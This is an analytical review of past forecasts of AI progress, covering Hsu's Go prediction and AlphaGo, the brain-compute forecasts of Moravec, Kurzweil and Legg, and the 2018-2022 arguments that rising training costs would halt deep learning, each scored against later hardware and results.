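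The target was so close that even a large error in points per ply did not change the forecast. At 115 points per ply, closing a 300-point gap takes about a hundredfold speed-up, which IBM could afford. In 1957, before anyone had measured how strength depended on search depth, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

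### Hsu's forecast for Go

Many people expected computers to take much longer to beat champions at Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) described Deep Blue's approach as powerless against Go. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the paper that year that a computer victory might take a hundred years or more. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* later cited his remark.

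In 2007, when the best Go programs couldn't beat good amateurs, Hsu wrote that engineers could build a world-champion-level machine within ten years using Deep Blue's brute-force method.

A Go position offers about 200 moves on average, which Hsu treated as nearly ten times as many as in chess. With alpha-beta pruning, the work for a 12-ply search grows with the sixth power of the number of moves, so Go should need about a million times as much work as chess. Hsu proposed to remove that factor with null-move pruning, in which the program skips its turn in the search and lets the opponent move twice in a row. If a shallow search shows that the program's position is still good, it stops analysing that line. Applied repeatedly, this reduces the growth per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves, which is less than four for Go. Deep Blue's growth factor in chess was about six, so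 a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies in Go.

Evaluating a Go position was harder because a program has to know which groups of stones the opponent can still capture, and working that out for one group may require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A board often has more than ten such groups, and they affect one another. Hsu hoped to store the result of each local fight and reuse it wherever nothing relevant had changed, which he thought might limit the search to between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions for the whole board.

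Hsu expected the speed to come from hardware. He estimated that a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, that using 480 such chips would give at least another factor of 100, and that ten years of chip progress would give 100 more. Together these would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, searching more than 100 trillion positions per second. That would be enough even if evaluating a position took as much computation as the high end of his estimate. His gut feeling was that one trillion positions per second would be enough.

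Hsu's last assumption was that top Go players look ahead about as far as top chess players. Nobody had measured how Go strength rose with search depth under this method, as Thompson had for chess, so Hsu borrowed the relation from chess. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied that Monte Carlo methods were more promising. These play out many games from a position, largely at random, and use the share of wins as the position's score, which avoids the need for a hand-written evaluation function. In 2009 a Monte Carlo program called Fuego beat a world-class player without a handicap on a small board, as IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* reported.

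### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, finally beat the Go champions. It beat a professional 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0. The ten-year period in Hsu's forecast ended in October 2017.

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from playing itself. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the search could concentrate on a few lines. An earlier experiment had shown that a trained network could replace much of the search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Chris Maddison and colleagues reported in 2014 that their network matched a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move. AlphaGo's developers said that in the 2015 match it evaluated thousands of times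 fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. By contrast, even Hsu's lower figure of a trillion positions per second was 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed.

The win still depended on computation, but developers had moved much of it from play into training, which Hsu's calculation left out. His compute requirement was therefore millions of times too high for the method that won. The date was right because a better method made that requirement irrelevant, so this report classes the forecast as right for the wrong reason.

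Hsu deserves some credit for giving a date and a standard of play when well-informed people were talking about a century, and for being right that general methods and a lot of hardware would succeed at Go. But his optimism would have led him to the same date if neural networks had failed, and his argument gave him no way to foresee that failure. His literal claim, that engineers could build a brute-force champion within ten years, remains untested because nobody had much reason to try after AlphaGo.

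## Matching the brain: the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Chess forecasters could use the champion's rating as their target. Forecasting a machine as capable as a person in general needs a different target, and Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all used the human brain. Their method was to estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, extend the falling price of computing, and find the year when an affordable machine would be as fast as a brain. The brain's speed indicates how much computing power it takes to run a human-like mind, but leaves open how much computation a machine needs to learn to be one.

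### Moravec and the retina

In the 1970s Moravec was writing robot vision programs at Stanford, where matching the views from two cameras could take hours. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only the right theories. But in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that AI researchers' machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems. He thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

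Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his ten-year forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a brain that performs about 10¹² operations a second. He redid the estimate of the brain's speed for *Mind Children* (1988) and again a decade later. Both times he started from the retina, because biologists understood its circuits and engineers had written vision programs that did a similar job.

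Moravec gives the later version of his estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

retina = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

brain = 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

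Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. His 1988 estimate was 10¹³, because he had scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons. He switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons would have given only 10¹², a hundredth of his estimate.

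Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a different estimate of the brain's computing power would also have passed if he had assumed a different fraction.

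In the last step of his forecast, Moravec argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so human-like machines would not arrive until their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

| Written | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Date for the hardware | Date for human-like machines |
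|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | about 10¹² | about 1988, in a crash programme | about 1988 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | about 2028 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine before 2030 | about 2038 |

Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, gives the last two dates for human-like machines, each forty years away when he forecast it. Readers still argue about whether his 1988 book predicted intelligent machines for 2028 or only the hardware for them. By 1998 he clearly gave separate dates for the two, with the hardware arriving about a decade earlier.

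### Kurzweil and the decade for software

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used Moravec's work on the retina, a model of human hearing and a simulation of part of the cerebellum to estimate the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. He used 10¹⁶ to be safe, and estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second. From his price chart, he projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2025. He thought special-purpose chips and the idle time of computers on the internet would bring that forward to about 2020.

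Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, so that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text has to tell the machine from a person. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he regarded hardware as "necessary but not sufficient" and thought researchers would learn the rest in time by reverse engineering the brain, because the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year.

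AI Impacts objects that the argument shows software progress to be fast in some sense but never measures it in years, so it does not establish that software will keep up with hardware. Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity has a similar weakness. It is when the computing power made each year would be a billion times that of all human brains, but nobody has shown why a billion is the right multiple.

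### Legg and the search for algorithms

Legg wrote *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) while he was a researcher at University College London, a year before he co-founded DeepMind. He noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10¹³ operations a second, Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought more compute would still help by speeding up the search for algorithms and making less efficient ones good enough.

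For ten years Legg had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025. In 2009 he turned this into a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The average was later because he gave some weight to the 2030s. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when equally qualified people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar dates, but conceded that his sample was probably biased.

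In 2011 Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. At the end of that year he said his forecast was unchanged, but these answers are inconsistent with his 2009 range. The 2009 range left at most a 10% chance for all the years after 2036 combined, while the 2011 answers left 10% for the years after 2050 alone.

### Did the hardware arrive on time?

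The answer depends on how we count operations. Moravec counted instructions on an ordinary processor, while chip makers advertise peak speeds that real programs rarely reach and count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The cards below also do eight times as many 8-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones, and trained neural networks usually work well with 8-bit numbers. The prices are Nvidia's US list prices for the card alone.

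| Graphics card | Year | List price | 32-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ |

Moravec's 1998 forecast got the date right. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a home graphics card, passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2018 if we count 8-bit operations, and the RTX 5090 did so in 2025 if we count 32-bit ones. The RTX 5090's $1,999 price is about $1,000 in 1997 dollars. His 1988 forecast was too cautious about home computers, since a $699 graphics card reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2017, thirteen years before he expected. It was right about supercomputers. In 2004 Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, which cost about $6 million, passed 10¹³.

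By Moravec's own standard, however, home computers still had only about 1/3,000 of the memory needed to match the brain. He estimated that a machine would need 100 million megabytes, one for each MIPS, and the RTX 5090 has about 32,000.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. In 2020, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second at 32 bits, or 3 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits, which is 1.5 to 2.4 orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ he forecast, though the 8-bit figure falls within the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ range he started from. For his chart to hold, computing per dollar had to grow about 2.2-fold a year for twenty years. At list prices, the RTX 5090 offered only 23% more operations per dollar than the RTX 3080 had more than four years earlier. Even at 8 bits, and with growth at Epoch AI's rate of 1.35-fold a year, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ operations a second until the mid-2030s.

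Legg's forecast for supercomputers was close. He expected the fastest one to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku had reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ by then, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, both on the standard 64-bit test. He was less accurate about home computers. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports a talk in which Legg assumed that desktops with 10¹⁵ operations a second would be widely available by the early 2020s. The fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 was 12 times slower than that at 32 bits.

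### What existed when the hardware arrived

If matching hardware soon brought matching ability, human-like machines should have appeared not long after each threshold.

| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | A supercomputer reached it | A home graphics card reached it, at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (Moravec, 1970s) | by 1997 | 2008 |
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2002 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2005 | 2025 |
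| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2011 | not yet |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned the same way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which reported that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. That was enough to match the brain by Moravec's 1970s estimate, but the best AI of the time could do little outside narrow tasks such as chess and dictation. By then Moravec had raised the requirement a hundredfold. He had reasons for each revision, but forecasts are hard to prove wrong when the requirement rises as the hardware approaches it.

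Cheap hardware didn't produce the ability either. In the talk that Wood describes, Legg presented a learning program that had mastered tic-tac-toe, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man. A few weeks later, he declared compute a settled issue. When a $699 card reached 10¹³ in 2017, AI had beaten the best Go players but couldn't hold a sensible conversation. In 2025, when a home card reached 10¹⁴ at 32 bits, AI agents still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By late 2026 the best agent could do a substantial share of them, so Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ came much closer to the arrival of useful general AI than his earlier estimates did. But those agents ran in data centres, and their developers had trained them on vastly larger machines.

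Moravec also expected robots to gain abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them, with lizard-like robots around 2010 and human-like reasoning around 2040. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which he expected by 2005, went on sale in 2002. The multipurpose robots he expected by 2010 did not appear on time, and machines became good at reasoning long before they could do housework. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

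Another of Moravec's images, from the 1998 paper, fits this much better. It compares computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

### The missing cost of learning

The arithmetic changes completely if we ask how long a brain-speed computer would take to train a modern model. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, running without a break, it would need:

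- about 95 years to train GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP)
- about 6,700 years to train GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP)
- about 158,000 years to train Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP)

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and has enough memory could in principle write almost 300 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

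Moravec anticipated part of this in 1997. He expected manufacturers to train robots on "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, and then copy the results into every machine. Such a factory computer would have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks and GPT-4 in nearly seven years. He was right that training would take place on much larger computers and the results would be copied, but the computing power he allowed for training was about right for 2020 and far too small for the models that followed.

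Legg's claim that compute was no longer the issue looks worse. Even with the methods of 2020, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2009 would have needed more than five years at full speed to train GPT-3. In practice, no one could have found or tested those methods at scale on the machines of 2009.

Moravec also erred in the opposite direction by underestimating how much people would pay. Grace (2015), who combined hardware prices with Moravec's brain estimate, wrote that a forecaster needs to know, among other things, how much anyone would spend on brain-scale hardware. Moravec's figure was about $1,000, but companies will pay far more for a machine that trains a model, because the model can serve millions of users. A cluster of 200,000 H100 chips does about 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, four million times Moravec's figure for the brain. At roughly $30,000 a chip, it costs about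 $6 billion, six million times his $1,000.

Moravec underestimated both the computation that capable AI would need and the money available to buy it, each by about 6.7 orders of magnitude, so the two errors almost cancel. If a human-level machine arrives around 2030, when he expected cheap brain-scale hardware, his date will be right in large part because of this coincidence. The same applies to Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Kurzweil was also wrong about the software, which he expected to come from copying the brain. Engineers instead got it by training networks on human text. Neuroscientists published the full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, only in 2024.

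Legg was closer on software. In 2009 he guessed that within ten years researchers would have learned generative models powerful enough to do the job of the cerebral cortex in an AI. GPT-3, a learned generative model, came out in 2020, though the methods he named, such as deep belief networks, didn't lead to it directly. He also predicted in 2011 that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came closest, but it arrived in 2022, more than two years late, and couldn't process sound.

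### How much the brain estimate matters

The usual objection is that nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The estimates Moravec and Kurzweil considered range from 10¹² to 10¹⁹ operations per second, depending on whether a computer would reproduce the brain's overall function or simulate its neurons. Kurzweil replied that exponential growth made such errors unimportant, because underestimating the requirement by a factor of a thousand would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and a factor of a million by about fifteen.

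That reply depended on his growth rate. At 1.35-fold a year, a factor of a thousand adds 23 years and a factor of a million adds 46. Spending has since grown much faster than chips have improved, so in practice the delay would be shorter, but it would depend on investors' willingness to pay rather than on a steady trend in price-performance.

Defenders of these forecasts point out that their dates now look better than those of more careful models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which also used brain estimates and added separate projections for training, spending and algorithms, put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern regards GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that the world Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil had described was here. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, people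 with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated the progress of the past 18 months most. AI experts also underestimated it, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

This is good evidence that the three were right to expect human-level AI within decades. It is much weaker evidence for their method, because the same method also produced Moravec's dates in the 1980s, and people remember the versions that came closest. Kurzweil also used Moravec's retina-based estimate as an input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The three forecasters' main advantage was that they took continued growth in computing seriously and assumed that general learning methods would eventually use it.

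### The dates still open

Kurzweil's deadline for a machine to pass the Turing test is 2029. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it adopted a persona. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a much harder test, in which three judges interview each candidate for two hours. The Turing test is a poor measure of Kurzweil's broader claim, because a machine can pass for human without being able to do most human work. His 2045 date is too far off to score.

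Legg's most likely year for human-level AI, 2025, has passed. VentureBeat judged in late November 2026 that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, even for the mathematical results. Legg had predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI when it came, so denials alone can't show whether it has arrived. He offered a better test in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A machine must perform a broad set of cognitive tasks at human level, and people who then try hard to find an ordinary task it fails must be unable to find one.

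Legg's median date of 2028 has not yet arrived. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies it to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expects AI that covers the full range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

Moravec's forecast of human-like competence in about 2038 cannot be judged yet either. His date is the latest of the three for human-level machines, and if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is roughly right, they will arrive about a decade before he expected.

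## Forecasts that rising compute costs would halt progress, 2018 to 2022

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg expected cheaper computing to bring capable machines. Between 2018 and 2022, other researchers used similar data to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. The largest training runs were growing much faster than chips were getting cheaper, so the cost of a record-breaking run was rising steeply. These researchers argued that at some point nobody would pay it, and that AI progress would then slow down if it depended on ever larger runs.

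Two groups argued this in enough detail to check. Neil Thompson of MIT and three co-authors measured how much compute it took to reduce errors on standard tests. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended a growth trend that OpenAI published in 2018.

### Fitting error against compute

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, began with a theoretical minimum. Error falls at best with the square root of the amount of training data, so cutting it by a factor of k takes at least k² times as much data. Neural networks also work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow k²-fold too. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two:

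compute ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

By this argument, a tenfold cut in error takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

To see how the field had done in practice, they went through 1,058 papers on five tasks, including classifying images, answering questions and translating text. The best data came from ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs, on which a model has to name the category of each new picture. They took each model's error rate and compute, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

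log(1/error) = a + b × log(compute)

The estimated slope b was 0.11, so compute grew with roughly the ninth power of the improvement (1 ÷ 0.11), with a 95% interval from the seventh power to almost the fourteenth. At the ninth power, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. Compute explained 43% of the variation between models.

Individual models fit this pattern reasonably well. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, IEEE Spectrum magazine, 2021) reports that the 2018 model NASNet-A made half as many errors as AlexNet, the 2012 model that made neural networks popular, but used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware supplied only a factor of six. The rest came from using more processors or running them longer, which costs money.

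Few papers on the other tasks reported enough detail for the same calculation, so for those tasks the group multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This cruder measure gave a power of 7.7 for question answering and about 50 for both translation and object detection.

### What lower error rates would cost

Thompson and colleagues extended the trend lines to error rates that nobody had reached. In July 2022, they published a revision based on 1,527 papers, and many of the estimates changed greatly.

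| Test and target error | 2020 version: FLOP | 2020 version: cost | 2022 version: FLOP | 2022 version: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | 10²⁶ | $10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10³³ | $10¹⁶ |
| COCO (finding objects in pictures), 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | 10²³ | $10⁶ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage), 2% | 10²⁴ | $10⁷ | 10²⁹ | $10¹² |
| English to French translation, 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | no estimate | no estimate |

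The 2020 version estimated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 10¹⁹ gigaflops (billions of operations) and cost $100 billion. The magazine article added that the training run would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

Two years of extra data cut the estimated cost of reaching the COCO target from a quadrillion dollars to a million, and raised that of the SQuAD target from ten million dollars to a trillion. Part of the SQuAD increase comes from a change in scoring. The error rate in the "today" row rose from 4.6% to 9.4%, apparently because the 2020 version used a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while the 2022 version counts only exact matches. Even so, extrapolations this sensitive to new data can show little more than the general direction. Thompson's group also tried a formula in which compute grows exponentially with improvement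 in performance. It fitted the 2020 data about as well but put the cost of the 5% ImageNet target at $10¹⁹ instead of $10¹¹.

The magazine article's $100 billion figure also doesn't follow from the ninth-power relationship it gives. Cutting the error from 11.5% in 2020 to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800, so the cost of a run would rise from about $1 million to roughly $2 billion. The published figure is 100,000 times the starting cost, which corresponds to a power of about 14, as the cruder measure gave for ImageNet.

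Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay these sums. They predicted that if researchers kept improving their models in the same way, costs would become prohibitive, so researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or progress would stagnate. The 2021 article extrapolated the error trend alone to a 5% error rate on ImageNet by 2025, then used the $100 billion price to argue that the trend would not last. Without a breakthrough in efficiency, they thought the field would probably return to systems built on expert knowledge. As evidence that cost was already a constraint, they could point to OpenAI, which had spent more than $4 million training GPT-3, then found a mistake and left it in because retraining was too expensive.

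### ImageNet, COCO and SQuAD after 2020

Error rates did start to fall more slowly. By mid-2022 the ImageNet accuracy record was 91.0%, set by Google's CoCa model. The error rate had fallen from 11.5% to 9% in two years. Google researchers reported 91.1% accuracy in 2023, and no published result had come close to 95% by 2025. On COCO, where the score measures how accurately a model finds and outlines objects, the record was 63.3 in mid-2022 and 66.0 in 2023, against a target of 70. On SQuAD 1.1, the best model in mid-2022 matched the reference answer exactly 90.6% of the time, against a target of 98%. Papers with Code, a website that tracked these records, closed in July 2025, so small later improvements may have attracted little notice.

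The forecast that deep learning would miss these targets has therefore held up. The cost curve may have been right, but it can't explain the stall by itself. The 2022 revision estimated that matching CoCa's accuracy would take about 10²³ FLOP and that reaching the 5% target would take about 567 times as much, or roughly 10²⁶. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed that level. xAI used about five times as much to train Grok 4, a language model, at roughly half the $1 billion in the forecast. Nobody seems to have used anything like that much compute on ImageNet, so the expensive end of the curve remains untested.

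When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to the revision's fit, they estimated that better methods reduced the ImageNet error by about 5% a year, in relative terms, at a fixed amount of compute. At that rate, the error would have fallen from 9.0% in mid-2022 to about 7.7% by mid-2025, but the published record barely changed.

Errors in the test explain part of the gap. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, the pictures used for scoring, are wrong. A model that named every picture correctly would score about 94%, and it could reach 95% only by repeating the labellers' mistakes. Models can learn to repeat some of them because the training pictures contain similar mistakes, so 94% is a soft limit. A power law fitted to the raw error leaves this limit out, whereas the Chinchilla formula includes a term, E, for unavoidable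 loss. If bad labels accounted for 6 points of error in both 2020 and 2022, the models' own error fell by 45% between those years, from 5.5 points to 3, while the raw error fell by only 22%, from 11.5 points to 9.

SQuAD has a similar problem. People score about 82% on it by the exact-match measure, because there are often several correct ways to word an answer. Models had passed that score well before 2022, and much of their remaining error was disagreement over wording.

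Researchers had also lost interest in these tests. A laboratory with $100 million to spend could gain a few points on ImageNet or train a language model that did things no earlier model could, and the language model attracted customers and investors. By 2026 developers were announcing new models with scores on tests such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. The COCO results are the best evidence that money was not the obstacle. The 2022 revision estimated that reaching its 30% target would cost about $1 million, a trivial sum for a large company, yet the published records of the next three years fell short of it. The curve may have been too optimistic there.

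The forecast was right about the scores but largely wrong about the reason, since bad labels and the move to other tests together seem to explain most of the stall. The broader claim, that computational limits would "soon be constraining for a range of applications", underestimated progress. It relied on a handful of old tests to measure the whole field and on the assumption that nobody would spend much more than a few million dollars on a training run.

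### Gwern's objection

When the paper came out in July 2020, Gwern complained that it estimated how performance scales with compute but ignored the researchers who had measured this directly by training the same kind of network at many sizes. Thompson's group had instead collected results from papers that differed in many ways at once. The complaint was fair, since the 2020 version did not cite the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published six months earlier.

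The 2022 revision added a section on that research and defended the group's own approach. It argued that controlled experiments miss innovations elsewhere in the field because they cover only the designs that one team chooses to build. They can also overstate how much a design would gain from more compute. If a model gets much worse when its developers shrink it, the curve through the small and large versions is steep, but that may only mean that the small versions are bad. Thompson and colleagues gave the example of NASNet, whose published curve implied an error of 6.85% at the compute used by one of the largest vision models, more than two percentage points below the actual record.

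This is a good reason to distrust some of the image results. It is of little use for judging language models, which developers went on to make a thousand times larger, with loss still falling. The revision left those models out because it covered only tests with exact right and wrong answers. This made error rates easier to measure but excluded the part of the field where extra compute was improving results most.

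### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Lohn and Musser took their trend from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known results since 2012. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

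The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned only by playing itself. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years.

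*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute used for the largest AI experiments. Even with compute prices falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, and the US government might spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, the same share of GDP it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

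log₁₀($200 billion ÷ $10 million) = 4.3 factors of ten

4.3 × (1.13 to 1.39 years) ≈ 5 to 6 years

A company limited to $20 billion could sustain the trend for about four years, and a thousandfold improvement in specialised chips would add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and might stop sooner.

Carey did not infer that AI progress would stop then. If the trend held for 3.5 years, the largest run would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for 18 years. At a middle estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second, that is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he thought might be enough for human-level AI if the learning algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. Grok 4's training compute came close to that total in 2025, more than three years later than the trend implied. AI agents were then failing nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index,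 so it was generous to assume an equally efficient algorithm.

Many people took the trend as a sign that AI was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued against this, citing drug development, where spending grew exponentially while the rate of new discoveries stayed about the same. On that view, rapidly growing compute could mean that each advance required more compute than the last, which is also how Thompson's group read their curves.

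### A training run that costs the whole US economy

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimated the cost of the trend from the prices Google charged to rent its chips. A petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, cost about $450. At that price, the 3,640 petaFLOPS-days used to train GPT-3 cost about $1.65 million. This estimate is deliberately low because it assumes that the chips always run at top speed. Keeping up with the trend would have required a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of about $450 million.

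From there the calculation is short. With US GDP at about $26 trillion in 2026, on their assumption of 3% growth a year:

doublings needed = log₂($26 trillion ÷ $450 million) ≈ 15.8

time needed = 15.8 × 3.4 months ≈ 54 months

Counting from the end of 2021, that gives June 2026. Under the same projection, a single training run would have cost as much by May 2023 as the search for the Higgs boson, and as much by October 2024 as a peak year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy.

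Cheaper chips would delay the date only slightly. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would double every 3.7 months instead of every 3.4, and the date would move to November 2026. If that amount doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and might already have done so.

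Forecasters also expected a shortage of chips and technical limits to slow progress before the money ran out. If the trend continued, training a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. Splitting a model across thousands of chips was also hard, because the chips have to pass results to one another, which causes delays. Some experts doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already used.

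They inferred that AI progress would slow rather than end abruptly. Algorithms had been improving, but the 25-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured was tiny compared with the growth in compute, so better methods were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. They expected researchers to turn to narrower problems, as DeepMind had done with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only a few weeks to train on 16 chips. They thought GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI was adapting GPT-3 into products instead of training something bigger. They advised the US government to spend more on attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute.

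### What broke

The trend that Lohn and Musser extended had ended before they wrote. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that their trend line projected for 2020. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, covered more models over a longer period and found that compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown fourfold a year, which is close to the rate between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

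OpenAI and Brockman overestimated the growth of compute, while Carey and CSET were right that its pace couldn't last. CSET's trend line implied that a training run would cost about $2.6 trillion by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, cost about $490 million to train, nearly what the trend line implied for the end of 2021.

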